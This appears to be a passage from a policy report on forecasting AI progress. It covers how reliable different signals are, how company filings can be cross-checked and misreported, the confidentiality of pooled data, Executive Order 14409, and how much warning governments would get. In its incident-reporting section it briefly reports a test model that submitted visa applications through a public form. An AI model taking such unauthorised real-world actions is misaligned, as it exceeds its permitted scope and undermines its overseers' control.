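| Scaling laws continuing to hold | Medium | No specific requirement |
| Specific predicted dates | Low | Estimates under the EU Code of Practice |
| Forecasts of economic impact | Low | Nothing |

The ratings measure how consistent and independent the signals are, not how accurately they predict a date. Changes in a company's estimate under the EU Code may therefore be more informative than the date itself. If a company moves its date for the same risk tier from 2029 to 2028, that is some evidence of faster progress even if both dates are wrong. But a single forecaster's revisions are noisy. According to Sarma and colleagues, in late 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo moved his forecast from about 2027 to about 2030, and within months he was moving his dates earlier again.

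The three signals with high ratings are probably less independent than they appear in the table. Forecasters move their dates earlier partly because they see compute growing, and investors buy more chips partly because they believe the forecasts. Sarma and colleagues describe this feedback and compare it to Moore's law, which began as an observation about computer chips and became a target that the industry planned around. An analyst who multiplied three likelihood ratios for these signals would repeat the mistake that turns 43 per cent into 69 per cent.

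Sarma and colleagues also suggest two triggers that should make governments reconsider plans based on long timelines. One is that AI systems can complete software projects lasting several weeks without help. The other is that AI has substantially automated more than half of AI research. Neither can be calculated from existing filings.

Officials could use METR's public tests for the software trigger once they had defined it. If "several weeks" means at least two working weeks, or 80 hours, and the model has to succeed half the time, METR's latest trend reaches the trigger in about May 2027. If it has to succeed 80 per cent of the time, and its time horizon at that level is a quarter as long, the date moves to about December 2027. Both dates are for METR's test tasks, and the dates for real projects would probably be later. The EU's technical files contain test results, but no rule requires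 every company to report a time horizon measured in the same way.

It is even harder to say whether the research trigger has been met, because that depends on what officials count. If they count working time, OpenAI's ratio of 3.1 agent days to each human day means that agents were doing 76 per cent of the research by mid-August 2026, and the company had passed the trigger around June. But if "substantially automated" means that the agent finishes without help, OpenAI had not reached 50 per cent even on the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

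No current law requires companies to report any version of this figure. OpenAI and Anthropic publish some measures voluntarily, but *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out that neither has proposed a level at which the measures would trigger limits.

Chan and colleagues advise governments to collect some automation figures confidentially, possibly as combined figures for the whole industry. Combining them could hide the event the trigger is meant to detect. If one company has automated 90 per cent of its research and four others 30 per cent, the average is 42 per cent and the trigger doesn't go off. Officials need at least the highest company's figure as well as the average.

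Sarma and colleagues warn against letting such triggers set off automatic responses. AI systems have passed professional exams and beaten tests that were meant to last for years, and policy hardly changed after any of these events. It is hard to specify in advance which threshold will matter, and people dispute its importance once AI systems reach it. Sarma and colleagues want governments to use triggers as occasions to re-examine old assumptions, and indicators to structure a continuing assessment.

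They also want that assessment to be frequent. If transformative AI arrives in the late 2020s, yearly reviews will be too slow, so they recommend following many imperfect signals in real time, somewhat as financial traders do. Their own study shows how quickly a review can become outdated. Early in 2026, it listed FrontierMath among the tests on which models performed well below experts, but by September models had nearly mastered it.

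However, monitoring more signals or checking them more often produces more false alarms. If each of ten independent signals has a 10 per cent chance of a false alarm in an ordinary quarter, the chance of at least one false alarm that quarter is 65 per cent. If a single signal has a 10 per cent chance of a false alarm at each check, and the checks are independent, checking it monthly instead of quarterly raises the chance of a false alarm within a year from 34 to 72 per cent.

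Requiring several signals to agree solves much of this problem. Suppose an office follows five independent signals, each with the 80 per cent detection rate and 10 per cent false alarm rate of the earlier example, and raises the alarm only when at least three agree. It would then catch 94 per cent of real shifts, and 85 per cent of its alarms would be real. This improvement depends on the signals failing for different reasons. If all five came from the same data, they would always agree, and only 30 per cent of alarms would be real, the same as with one signal.

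### Checking filings against outside evidence

Evidence from outside the companies is useful partly because its errors tend to differ from those in the companies' reports. If a company miscounts its chips, the mistake won't affect the chipmaker's sales records or the electricity bill.

Comparing chip sales with developers' filings is probably the simplest check. IFP recommends that BIS use chipmakers' information about their customers to keep a registry of AI chips. Suppose the registry shows that a developer has bought 500,000 H100s, but its filings account for only 380,000. The other 120,000 could perform about 3.7 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days at 40 per cent of their 16-bit peak, well above the American reporting thresholds. The developer may have an innocent explanation, such as chips that are not yet installed or are rented to another company. Officials would still know what to ask about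 and how large an undisclosed training run those chips could support.

Electricity use gives a second estimate. If each H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, the reported 380,000 chips should draw around 530 megawatts at full load. A reading of 700 megawatts would suggest that the missing chips were running too. A low reading would be harder to interpret, because the chips might be idle or waiting for repairs.

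Power use may also help show what the chips are doing. IFP describes meters that would infer the type of work in a data centre from its power draw without revealing the company's data. The technology is immature, and by optimistic counts only about 50 people worldwide work on verifying how others use AI chips.

IFP wants US intelligence agencies to look for unreported data centres by combining satellite images and infrared readings with human sources, intercepted communications and chip supply records. It compares the task to tracking nuclear weapons material. Large training runs may become harder to hide, because the Electric Power Research Institute projects that a single run could need 4 to 14 gigawatts by 2030.

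These sources mostly measure chips and buildings, so they can't show that a company has found a better training method. If filings reported a sudden efficiency gain while chip sales and power use stayed on trend, those steady trends wouldn't be evidence against the filings, because a better method needs no extra chips. To check the claim, officials would need independent tests of the model as well as the company's compute records.

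Outside evidence often has to replace filings from foreign developers. Toner and colleagues suggest that the US and its allies consider collecting intelligence on foreign companies' automated research, especially where those companies don't share information voluntarily. IFP's plan for watching Chinese companies includes a joint team from several US agencies, whose analysts would see the raw intelligence and prepare lists of warning signs. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes similar lists for the risk of people losing control of AI systems, separating theoretical signs from documented ones.

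Officials who watch only Chinese territory can miss models that Chinese companies train on chips abroad. According to the White House, the Chinese company Moonshot AI trained its Kimi K3 model on Nvidia chips it accessed through cloud services in Thailand. Satellite images of China would not have shown that run, and a chip registry might have shown only the cloud company's name. Officials would also have needed the cloud company's records of who rented the chips and for how long.

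American filings can also give some warning about foreign developers. IFP estimates that Chinese models trail the American frontier by about eight months, so if a US company reports a new hacking ability in January, Chinese developers might have it by September. IFP used similar reasoning to predict that Chinese organisations could widely deploy a model as capable as Claude Mythos by the end of 2026. The estimate assumes that Chinese developers build the model themselves. If they stole the American model's weights, they could have the capability almost immediately, so officials also need to know how well the company guards its weights.

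## Misreporting, confidentiality and the pooling of data

Most of the errors discussed so far were honest, such as a change of test or two ways of counting compute. But a company that expects officials to act on its filings also has reasons to distort them. Even when the figures are accurate, the law and the small number of companies limit what officials can do with them, because each company has secrets to protect.

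### How a filing can mislead

A developer may gain from either understating or overstating its model's capabilities. If a high hacking score brings extra safeguards or a delayed release, the developer benefits from a low one. A company that is raising money or bidding for a defence contract would rather look advanced. In March 2024 two small investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a combined $400,000 to settle US charges that they had exaggerated their use of AI to customers. Officials can sometimes catch misreporting by comparing what a company tells different audiences. If it tells investors that its model can do a week's work unattended but tells a regulator that the model can do only a day's, officials should ask it to explain the difference.

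Misleading reports often contain nothing false. In April 2025 Meta advertised that its Llama 4 Maverick model ranked second on LMArena, a site where people vote between two anonymous answers. Meta had entered an experimental version tuned for conversation, and disclosed this in the small print. The version the public could download later ranked 32nd. Researchers found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on the site before the launch. If 27 equally good models each have a true score of 100, and luck moves each result by about 5 points, the highest result will be about 110. A reporting form should therefore ask how many versions the company tested, and whether the tested version is the one it uses or sells.

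Companies also design around thresholds. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of powerful chips that could exchange data at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, a version of a restricted chip with the speed cut to 400. This was legal, and officials tightened the rule a year later. An AI developer could similarly plan a run of 9.9 × 10²⁵ operations to stay below a threshold of 10²⁶, or split a larger run between two subsidiaries. American banking law makes it a crime to split a cash deposit to avoid the $10,000 reporting threshold, and AI regulators could add up all the runs that contribute to one model. They could also look for a suspicious cluster of runs just below the threshold for heavier duties, but only if companies had to report those smaller runs too.

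As with honest errors, a constant bias harms a forecast less than a growing one. Suppose horizons double every 3.6 months, and a company first reports an honest figure of 27 hours but understates by a further 10 per cent each quarter. The doubling time will appear to be 4.4 months, and a horizon of 167 hours will be forecast to arrive in 11.6 months instead of 9.5. After three quarters, the reported horizon would be 27 per cent too low. Independent tests might easily miss an error of that size, since METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours.

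Pooling gives little protection against misreporting when companies have the same motive to misreport. Libor, once the main benchmark for interest rates, was based on reports from a panel of banks, each stating the rate it would have to pay to borrow. During the 2008 financial crisis, several banks reported rates that were too low, because a high rate would have suggested that they were in trouble. The calculation discarded the highest and lowest quarters of the reported rates, which would have dealt with one dishonest bank but not with several reporting low rates together. Taking the median of five AI companies' forecasts would likewise fail to correct for several companies misreporting in the same direction.

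### Penalties, audits and whistleblowers

A developer profits from a false filing if the gain exceeds the penalty multiplied by the chance of being caught. California's SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation. OpenAI, with revenue running at $50 billion a year, takes in $1 million about every ten minutes. The EU can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover for a misleading answer to a formal request, which is $1.5 billion on a turnover of $50 billion. If officials caught one false statement in ten, the expected penalty for a developer of that size would be up to $150 million in the EU and up to $100,000 in California.

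Federal law also makes it a crime to lie to the US government about something material, even in a voluntary report. But prosecutors would struggle to use any of these laws against a company that had truthfully reported only its least impressive test result. Standard tests would do more than higher fines to prevent such selective reporting.

Auditors can check the records behind a filing. On 29 September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred term for AI (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that in December the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month. They also aim to have independent board committees meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance. The pledges are voluntary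 and set no date for the auditors to finish. The audits are about safety, so they may never cover compute totals or time horizons unless someone adds those to the auditors' job.

It also matters who chooses the auditor. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran an experiment with factories in Gujarat, India. Auditors chosen and paid by the factories reported that 7 per cent of the factories broke the limit for particle pollution, when the true share was 59 per cent. When the economists instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and repeated some of their measurements, the auditors reported much more accurately and the factories cut their pollution. Under the December pledges each AI company hires its own auditor, which is closer to the arrangement that produced the inaccurate reports.

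Measurements under ordinary conditions can catch what a planned inspection misses. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and run more cleanly during it. Researchers discovered the difference by driving the cars on the road, where some emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. The equivalent for AI would be comparing the scores developers report with how their models perform for customers. This works only after release, so for internal models officials depend more on records and on developers' employees.

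Employees are often the only people who know that a company left out its best result. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to promise not to criticise it, or risk losing shares they had already earned. SB 53 now protects some employees who report problems, mainly those whose job involves managing the risk of serious incidents. IFP notes that these employees must reasonably believe the company's activities create a catastrophic danger or break the law. An engineer who knows that a quarterly figure is a third too low may not qualify on either ground. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill from May 2025, would cover reports of legal violations and dangers to national security more generally. If the bill passed, a legal duty to file accurate figures would also help whistleblowers, because a false filing would clearly be a violation.

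A report can also be accurate but late. In October 2026, Anthropic told the State Department that a test model had submitted visa applications through a public form, one in May and 19 in August (Aydogan, 2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*). Either slow detection or reluctance to report could explain the delay. The White House's task force on AI, the Super Intelligence Force, then called incident reporting mandatory but named no penalties. According to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026), the force has no statutory authority, so a company that refused might face political pressure but not a fine.

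Officials could instead reduce the motive to mislead. American statistical agencies can promise by law to use a company's answers only for statistics, and an employee who breaks the promise faces up to five years in prison. A developer would have less reason to understate its progress on a form that no regulator could use against it. But an analyst who learned from such a form that a company had a dangerous model couldn't pass on the company's name, which is a serious drawback for AI. Congress could write an exception for imminent danger, but developers would then answer somewhat less honestly in those cases.

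### How a total reveals one company's figure

With only a handful of AI companies, publishing industry totals doesn't keep each company's figures secret. It works better as a compromise between secrecy and use in industries with thousands of companies, such as baking. Suppose three AI companies report 50, 45 and 5 units of compute, and the government publishes the total of 100. The second company can subtract its own 45 to learn that the other two have 55 between them. If it guesses that the largest has all 55, its estimate is only 10 per cent too high.

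Statistical agencies have rules for spotting totals like this. The simplest requires a minimum number of contributors, often three, and this total passes. A dominance rule withholds a total if the largest few companies account for too much of it, for example if the top two have more than 85 per cent. The p-per-cent rule tests for the subtraction directly. If x₁ is the largest figure, x₂ the second largest and T the total, the agency withholds the total when:

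T − x₁ − x₂ < (p / 100) × x₁

The left side is the combined total reported by all the smaller companies, which is also the second company's error when it guesses the largest figure. The table applies the rules to three invented industries, with p set at 20.

| Companies' figures | Second company's guess for the largest | Error | Top two's share | Publish? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50, 45, 5 | 55 | 10% | 95% | No |
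| 60, 30, 4, 3, 2, 1 | 70 | 17% | 90% | No |
| 50, 20, 15, 10, 5 | 80 | 60% | 70% | Yes |

The industry with six companies fails and the one with five passes, because the result depends on how much the smaller companies contribute. American antitrust agencies used to offer a stricter rule of thumb for competitors who pooled price and cost data through a third party. It required at least five contributors, none with more than a quarter of the total, and data more than three months old. All three industries in the table would fail it. The agencies withdrew the guidance in 2023, so AI companies that pooled their own figures without the government would have less legal certainty than before.

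These tests can still be too lenient, because rivals already know something about one another. If the second company in the first example knows the smallest company's figure to within 30 per cent, it can work out that the largest company's figure is between 48.5 and 51.5. Public estimates like Epoch AI's make such guesses easier. If the smallest company publishes its own figure, the second can calculate the largest company's figure exactly.

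Publishing a series of totals reveals more about individual companies than publishing a single total. Suppose a fourth company starts filing in April and the government revises January's total from 100 to 112 to include it. Anyone who sees both totals can work out that the fourth company had 12 units in January.

Other statistics can also reveal a single company's figure. The median of five companies' forecasts is one company's forecast, although readers may not know whose. The maximum is also one company's figure, and in AI most people could guess which company it is. But officials most need the maximum if they are worried about the first company to automate its research.

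Companies could also use cryptography to calculate a total without revealing their individual figures. Employers in Boston have pooled wage data this way to study pay gaps. But once the total is released, the second company can still subtract its own figure from it, and officials could not check the individual figures because they would never have seen them.

### What to publish and what to keep

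A government could publish the total as a normalised index. This hides the amounts until somebody learns the true total for any one quarter, from a leak or a company's accounts. They can then convert the whole series back into amounts.

Publishing a range instead of an exact total reveals less about each company but makes the trend harder to measure. In the example with three companies, the second company could infer from a published range of 80 to 120 only that the other two together have between 35 and 75. If compute grows fivefold a year, the difference between 80 and 120 is about three months of growth, which is acceptable in a long-range forecast. But if the next quarter's range is 120 to 180, compute could have stayed flat or grown by as much as 2.25-fold. Ranges are therefore adequate for forecasting a rough date but nearly useless for detecting a change in the growth rate.

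The government could instead name the companies and publish their figures. IFP argues that the public interest in how each company automates its research outweighs the commercial sensitivity. Companies would no longer need to be kept anonymous, and outsiders could check the forecasts. However, investors and rivals would also read the filings, which would give companies more reason to slant them.

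Giving full figures only to cleared staff preserves the most information. The staff could follow each company separately, see the highest figure and compare filings with chip sales. But very few people would check their reasoning, and expert forecasters who look at the same data often disagree by years. A government could also clear a small panel of outside forecasters and publish everyone's forecasts without the data. A published forecast that a capability has a 40 per cent chance of arriving by June reveals little about any one company, and people can score it afterwards. The staff and the panel would need strict rules on trading shares, since early knowledge of an unreleased model could be worth a lot.

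### Which office holds which data

No government has tried any of this with a full set of figures, because different offices hold different parts.

| Office | Data that bear on timing | Can it demand them? | Main limit on sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's Office of Emergency Services | Summaries of internal-use risk, incident reports | Yes | It may pass on incident reports, but has no express power to pass on the summaries |
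| New York's Department of Financial Services | Disclosure statements and incident reports, from January 2027 | Yes | Depends partly on its rules |
| EU AI Office | Compute notices, technical files, Code signatories' timeline estimates | Yes, apart from the estimates | Foreign authorities need a confidentiality agreement |
| UK AI Security Institute | Its own test results since 2023 | No | Terms agreed with companies |
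| CAISI | Its own test results | No | Terms agreed with companies, trade secrets law |
| US National Security Agency (NSA) | Classified tests of hacking ability | No | Security clearances |
| BIS | 2024 survey answers, export licence records | Yes, for exports | Confidentiality rules for each collection |

Rivals are fairly unlikely to obtain companies' filings through freedom-of-information requests, though companies often worry about this. SB 53 exempts its confidential reports from California's public records law. The federal Freedom of Information Act exempts confidential commercial information. In 2019 the Supreme Court read that exemption broadly, to cover information that a company normally keeps private, at least if the government has promised to keep it private too.

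Confidentiality rules make it hard to move data between offices. Under the Trade Secrets Act, a federal employee who reveals a company's secrets without legal authority can lose their job and go to prison for up to a year. Congress can authorize sharing, but without a clear law a cautious official will probably refuse. The EU's AI Act lets the Commission exchange confidential information with foreign regulators only where the two sides have an agreement that protects it. The Act also lets officials request only data that are strictly necessary for assessing risk and using their legal powers. A company could argue that collecting data every quarter for forecasting goes beyond that.

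Politics can also interrupt voluntary sharing. In September 2026 Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until a US review. According to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), the reported reason was to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models. Less than three weeks later, The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) carried a report by the Telegraph that the administration had reversed the decision. Both accounts rest on press reports, and neither the White House nor the companies commented publicly at the time. If they are right, the interruption was short. A longer one would have left a gap in one of the few government records that go back to 2023, and the UK institute could not have compelled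 anyone to fill it.

### Executive Order 14409

An order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 now provides the main American channel for testing unreleased models. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), instructs agencies to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. The director of the NSA then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may ask for that decision while a model is in development, and may give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The order sets conditions on confidentiality and rules out any mandatory licence.

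If the NSA gave every model the same tests for one dangerous capability, it would have comparable results, often from before the models' release. These could be some of the best forecasting data that any government has. Companies can't easily tune a model to tests they haven't seen, but they could still submit a weaker version or withhold the software tools that would help it do well.

The order leaves gaps for forecasters. It covers only hacking and leaves out compute figures and training plans. Developers can also decline to take part, although Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, calls the result a de facto licensing system. If companies believe that a high score will delay their release, they will have a reason to want a low one, whatever the order says about licences.

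Outsiders can't tell how the arrangement works. The White House finished the voluntary framework in August but had not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was still unpublished by mid-October, and Conner found it unclear which models it covered or whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Gold (2026) reports in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* that more than two dozen organisations from the left and the right asked for its release. Keeping the test questions secret makes them harder to game, but keeping secret who must be tested, and when, has no such benefit and prevents outsiders from spotting gaps in the data.

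Secrecy also affects companies unequally. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, points out that the big companies have read the rules while the government largely left open-source developers out of the preview. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, reported that the plan in August was to exempt lower-cost open models. The NSA would lose early access to those models, but this matters less than it may seem because it can download an open model on the day it appears and run the same tests. It could therefore keep its series of test results complete.

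### One analytical centre

Several proposals would bring the scattered data, or at least its analysis, together. IFP would give CAISI at least $84 million a year and 184 staff, and make it the government's central source of expertise on AI. CAISI would work with the Defense and Energy departments and the intelligence agencies, and have a direct line to a senior White House or cabinet official. Its staff inside companies could notice changes in how those companies test or count. Knowing about these changes would help forecasters more than another year of inconsistent numbers.

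Intelligence officials could make the forecasts instead of a civilian agency. SCSP's *Memorandum for President Trump on the Intelligence Community* proposes that the Director of National Intelligence have the National Intelligence Council, which writes long-range assessments, compare technological trends in the US and its rivals. The council's analysts have clearances, can see secret reports on Chinese companies and are used to writing warnings. But allied governments and outside experts would see less of their work than of a civilian agency's.

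The administration has so far moved towards the intelligence and defence side. The Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs the Super Intelligence Force. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that Emil Michael, an undersecretary of defence, will build a reporting system to give early warning of breaches, hacks and similar problems. On 15 October the force began a 120-day period, due to end on 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. The reporting system is for incidents, so it will record only alarms about existing models unless somebody adds regular measurements.

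CAISI differs greatly from what IFP proposes. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) describes a tiny office that has no permanent leader, has stopped publishing its research and has staff who report to the White House. That raises doubts about its independence, and the direct line to a senior official in IFP's plan could add to them. Forecasts are useful partly because they can be unwelcome, but an office that depends on the White House may hesitate to publish one that contradicts the President's policy.

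The most serious objection to a single centre is that it concentrates power. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Officials who made such choices while holding every developer's plans could favour one company or threaten another that had displeased them. The government also has its own uses for the capabilities it measures. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the order has agencies assess how models could serve both offensive and defensive cyber operations. The best protection is probably for the forecasters to work separately from anyone who approves releases or awards contracts, and to report to Congress as well as the President.

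Cost is a weaker objection. IFP's budget is about $457,000 per staff member, and most of the staff would be testing models or advising agencies rather than forecasting. Anthropic spends $84 million on compute and infrastructure in less than a day. Good staff are harder to find than money. Of the people who worked on the Carnegie Endowment study of SB 53 that Ziosi co-wrote, one is now at California's Office of Emergency Services, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI. Such moves spread expertise, but an official who has read a company's secrets may soon afterwards work for its rival.

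Government staff placed inside companies may become reluctant to challenge them. US bank regulators have long stationed examiners in the largest banks, and after the 2008 crisis a review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that its supervisors had been too deferential. IFP's proposal would also let CAISI pay companies for research and security work, which would give CAISI's staff another reason to stay on good terms with them. Rotating staff every year or two would help, though each newcomer would need time to learn how the company measures things.

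A central database would also attract spies. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers had stolen background records on more than 21 million people from its personnel office. In 2023 Chinese hackers read the emails of the Commerce Secretary, whose department includes CAISI and BIS. A file showing which American company was ahead, by how much and when its next model was due would be valuable to a rival government even if it contained no technical secrets.

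The centre can reduce the damage by collecting less. To follow a trend, forecasters need dates, compute totals, test scores and a measure of efficiency. They don't need model weights or descriptions of new training methods, which a foreign laboratory would most want to copy. Inspectors could look at those on the company's premises and confirm the reported figures without taking the details away.

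## How much notice governments would get and whether they would use it

A government can act on a warning only if some time is left once it has received the information, analysed it and decided what to do:

usable notice = lead time − reporting delay − analysis delay − decision delay

Lead time here starts at the first sign that a company could have reported. The reporting delay is the easiest part to calculate because it depends mostly on how the filing scheme is designed.

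### From a filing to usable notice

Under the quarterly scheme that the Commerce Department proposed in 2024, a company that made an unplanned change on 1 January, such as moving a large cluster from customer service to reinforcement learning, would have until 15 April to report it and then 30 days to answer questions. Officials would get the details in mid-May, about 135 days after the change. By then, a quantity that doubles every 3.6 months would have grown about 2.3-fold. The wait could be longer, because the proposal set no deadline for BIS to send its questions, and an incomplete answer followed by a clarification could add another 21 days.

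A 100-day training run that began on 1 January would finish around 10 April, before the first notice was due. But if the company had planned a run to start between 16 July and 15 October and disclosed that plan, its report would be due by 15 April and its answers to any questions by mid-May. Officials would then have the details 62 to 153 days before training started.

The table compares these cases with more frequent filing. It assumes that the activity leads to a new capability after 290 days, and that officials need 30 days for analysis and 60 to decide. (These three figures are invented.)

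| Scheme | When officials have the details | Growth by then | Usable notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly, activity starts on the first day | 135 days after the start | 2.3-fold | 65 days |
| Quarterly, activity starts mid-quarter | 90 days after | 1.8-fold | 110 days |
| Monthly, activity starts on the first day | 75 days after | 1.6-fold | 125 days |
| Report within six days of the event | 36 days after | 1.3-fold | 164 days |
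| Quarterly, with truthful six-month plans | 62 to 153 days before | None | 262 to 353 days |

Governments would get far more notice from truthful plans than from faster filing. But a company can honestly answer that it hasn't decided yet, and the fastest-moving companies may do the least planning. Reports triggered by specific events are a useful backup, provided the law defines those events clearly enough that a company can't argue they never happened.

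A reporting delay matters less when a trend is steady, because forecasters can extend an old figure to the present. It matters most when the pace changes or a company does something new.

Faster decisions can add as much notice as faster filing. If officials cut their decision time from 60 days to 14 by preparing options in advance, they gain 46 days, compared with 39 days from replacing monthly filing with six-day reports.

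American officials have accepted a much shorter period in the one scheme that now gives them early access to models. A draft of Executive Order 14409 allowed up to 90 days of government access. According to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*, industry representatives objected that this would slow product releases, and the signed order allows up to 30 days. The lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that some industry officials had wanted 14. The capability already exists by the time the government gets access, and an agency that took 90 days to analyse and decide would finish two months after other trusted partners had received the model.

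### How long the measures take

Most of the things a government might do in response take at least a few months. The figures below come from past cases and official deadlines, except the figure for software repair, which is a proposal.

| Measure | Time needed |
|---|---|
| Emergency instructions on defending federal networks | 30 days to issue |
| Mandatory survey under existing powers | 3 months (BIS, 2023 to 2024) |
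| Hiring one federal employee | About 100 days on average in the early 2020s |
| New federal reporting rule | Over 10 months to a proposal, still not final after almost 15 (BIS) |
| State law | 9 months to signature, 3 more to take effect (California's SB 53) |
| EU AI Act | Over 5 years from proposal to the power to fine developers of general-purpose models |
| National programme to repair open-source software | 3 years |
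| Nuclear arms treaty | Under 2 years from first talks to entry into force (New START), over 12 years (START I) |

Some of these times cover only the start of the work. Executive Order 14409 gave agencies 30 days to issue cyber defence directives and set up a clearinghouse for software flaws, and 60 days to widen the routes for hiring cybersecurity specialists. A directive still has to reach the people who run old machines, and a new evaluator may need a security clearance and some months of practice. A law also takes time to work after it takes effect. In the Carnegie study, Ziosi and others found that California was still making basic choices about how to apply SB 53 more than a year after it passed.

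With 65 days of usable notice, a government could issue instructions and ask for more tests, but it couldn't hire many people. Even 353 days, the best case in the first table, is too short for a three-year repair programme or most treaties.

IFP's August 2026 report estimated that the United States had about four months to prepare before Chinese organisations could widely deploy models like Claude Mythos. Its main proposal for repairing open-source software, Operation Patchlight, would take three years. IFP also estimates that AI's hacking abilities double about every five months, which would mean roughly 150-fold growth over three years. The same improvement would help defenders find and fix flaws, so the programme needn't fall behind by nearly that much. But it has to begin long before anyone can test the models it is meant to defend against, when forecasts are least precise.

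### What can start on a weak warning

Weather forecasters have a simple rule for this problem. If a precaution costs C and would prevent a loss of L, it is worth taking when the probability p of the event satisfies:

p > C / L

A warning too weak to justify halting the largest training runs can easily justify hiring more evaluators, even if such warnings are wrong more often than right. Suppose 20 more evaluators would cost $10 million a year and help prevent $1 billion of damage if a dangerous hacking model arrived. They are worth hiring if the chance of its arrival that year is above 1 per cent. If stopping the largest training runs for three months would cost $20 billion and prevent $40 billion of damage, the chance would have to exceed 50 per cent to justify stopping them. These figures are all invented, and in practice the damage prevented is very hard to estimate.

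Some measures are worth taking even if the warning is wrong, and IFP makes this one of its five criteria for acting now. Updating old hospital software would help because criminals already exploit it. IFP would also spend $80 million a year on detecting new pathogens in wastewater and in samples from travellers and clinics, and would stockpile respirators. Both would be useful in an ordinary pandemic. Drafting a law without passing it and exchanging basic information with China through the existing AI dialogue would also cost little. Equipment for developing ways to verify an AI agreement might cost tens of millions of dollars, far less than switching off whole data centres because nobody can check what they are doing.

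Sarma and colleagues sort policies similarly. They would fund evaluation and technical expertise whatever the timeline. In their view, security measures should respond to demonstrated capabilities and assume the shorter of the plausible timelines, while help for workers can wait for signs of job losses. They add that retraining schemes and unemployment funds take years of legislative and administrative work, so governments have to build them before the losses appear.

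The same reasoning should apply to security. If officials wait for a model to demonstrate a capability, they may have only the months until its release, or until a competitor catches up, to prepare. It makes sense to split a measure into a slow part that can start now and a fast part that waits for strong evidence. For example, an agency could list every hospital that runs unsupported software this year and order emergency replacements only when a model passes some test.

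The costs of cheap precautions add up. Sarma and colleagues warn that planners can justify almost any spending by pointing to a small chance of catastrophe. They also note that bad rules can favour large companies over small ones and discourage research, and that nobody will be able to count the research that never happens. A government should therefore give even its low-cost measures a budget and a review date.

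### *The Closing Window*

One argument for acting on weak warnings is that governments may be unable to act later. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) asks whether governments could still restrain AI development if they decided to do so in the future. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has argued for an international halt to advanced AI development.

The paper starts from one possible form of restraint, in which states would ban training runs above a compute threshold, move large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres and track new chips from the factory. They would also restrict research that makes the threshold less effective, and check one another's compliance. These measures target training because it is much easier to detect than running a model. A frontier model might need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train, but can then run on a small cluster.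 Once a dangerous model exists, its owner has no known way to prove to a rival country that it has deleted every copy.

Barnett then lists 15 ways in which this system could become harder or impossible to set up, and rates how easily governments could reverse each one. Five are almost impossible to reverse, including better algorithms and the creation or release of a catastrophically dangerous model. Six are difficult to reverse, including the spread of untracked chips and society's growing dependence on AI. Four are reversible, including the political influence of AI companies. Because nobody knows in advance where the points of no return lie, Barnett wants governments to act early and require companies to report capabilities, incidents and stocks of chips, so that officials can anticipate dangerous systems before anyone trains them.

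On this argument, governments would need a warning by the start of training, which is much earlier than release. A quarterly report about an unplanned run would come too late. Only truthful plans would reliably come in time, and they would work as warnings only if officials could infer from them that the model would be dangerous. That inference is the hardest step in forecasting from compute.

There is good evidence that better algorithms are reducing the compute needed for a given capability, but the rate is uncertain. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Suppose a dangerous model takes 10²⁶ operations to train today, and governments can't reliably detect training runs below 10²⁴. Such a model would fall below that threshold in about 4.2 years at the slow rate and about 13 months at the fast rate, and a government would plan very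 differently for these two timelines.

The evidence on hardware is more mixed. Smuggling and legitimate sales are spreading chips to more places, but most of the world's AI computing power is still in relatively few large data centres, and a small number of factories make nearly all the advanced chips. Barnett acknowledges both points and thinks a way to make chips without huge factories is unlikely to emerge soon. Governments could probably still find most of the hardware for some years, but a ban might fail if enough chips for one large training run went untracked.

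The political premise currently looks weakest. Industry got the government's access period cut from 90 days to 30, which fits Barnett's concern about company influence, but public alarm can also grow with AI's capabilities. After Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) told companies to expect more congressional oversight and enforcement in the coming year. Governments could therefore become more willing to restrain AI even as their technical means of doing so weaken.

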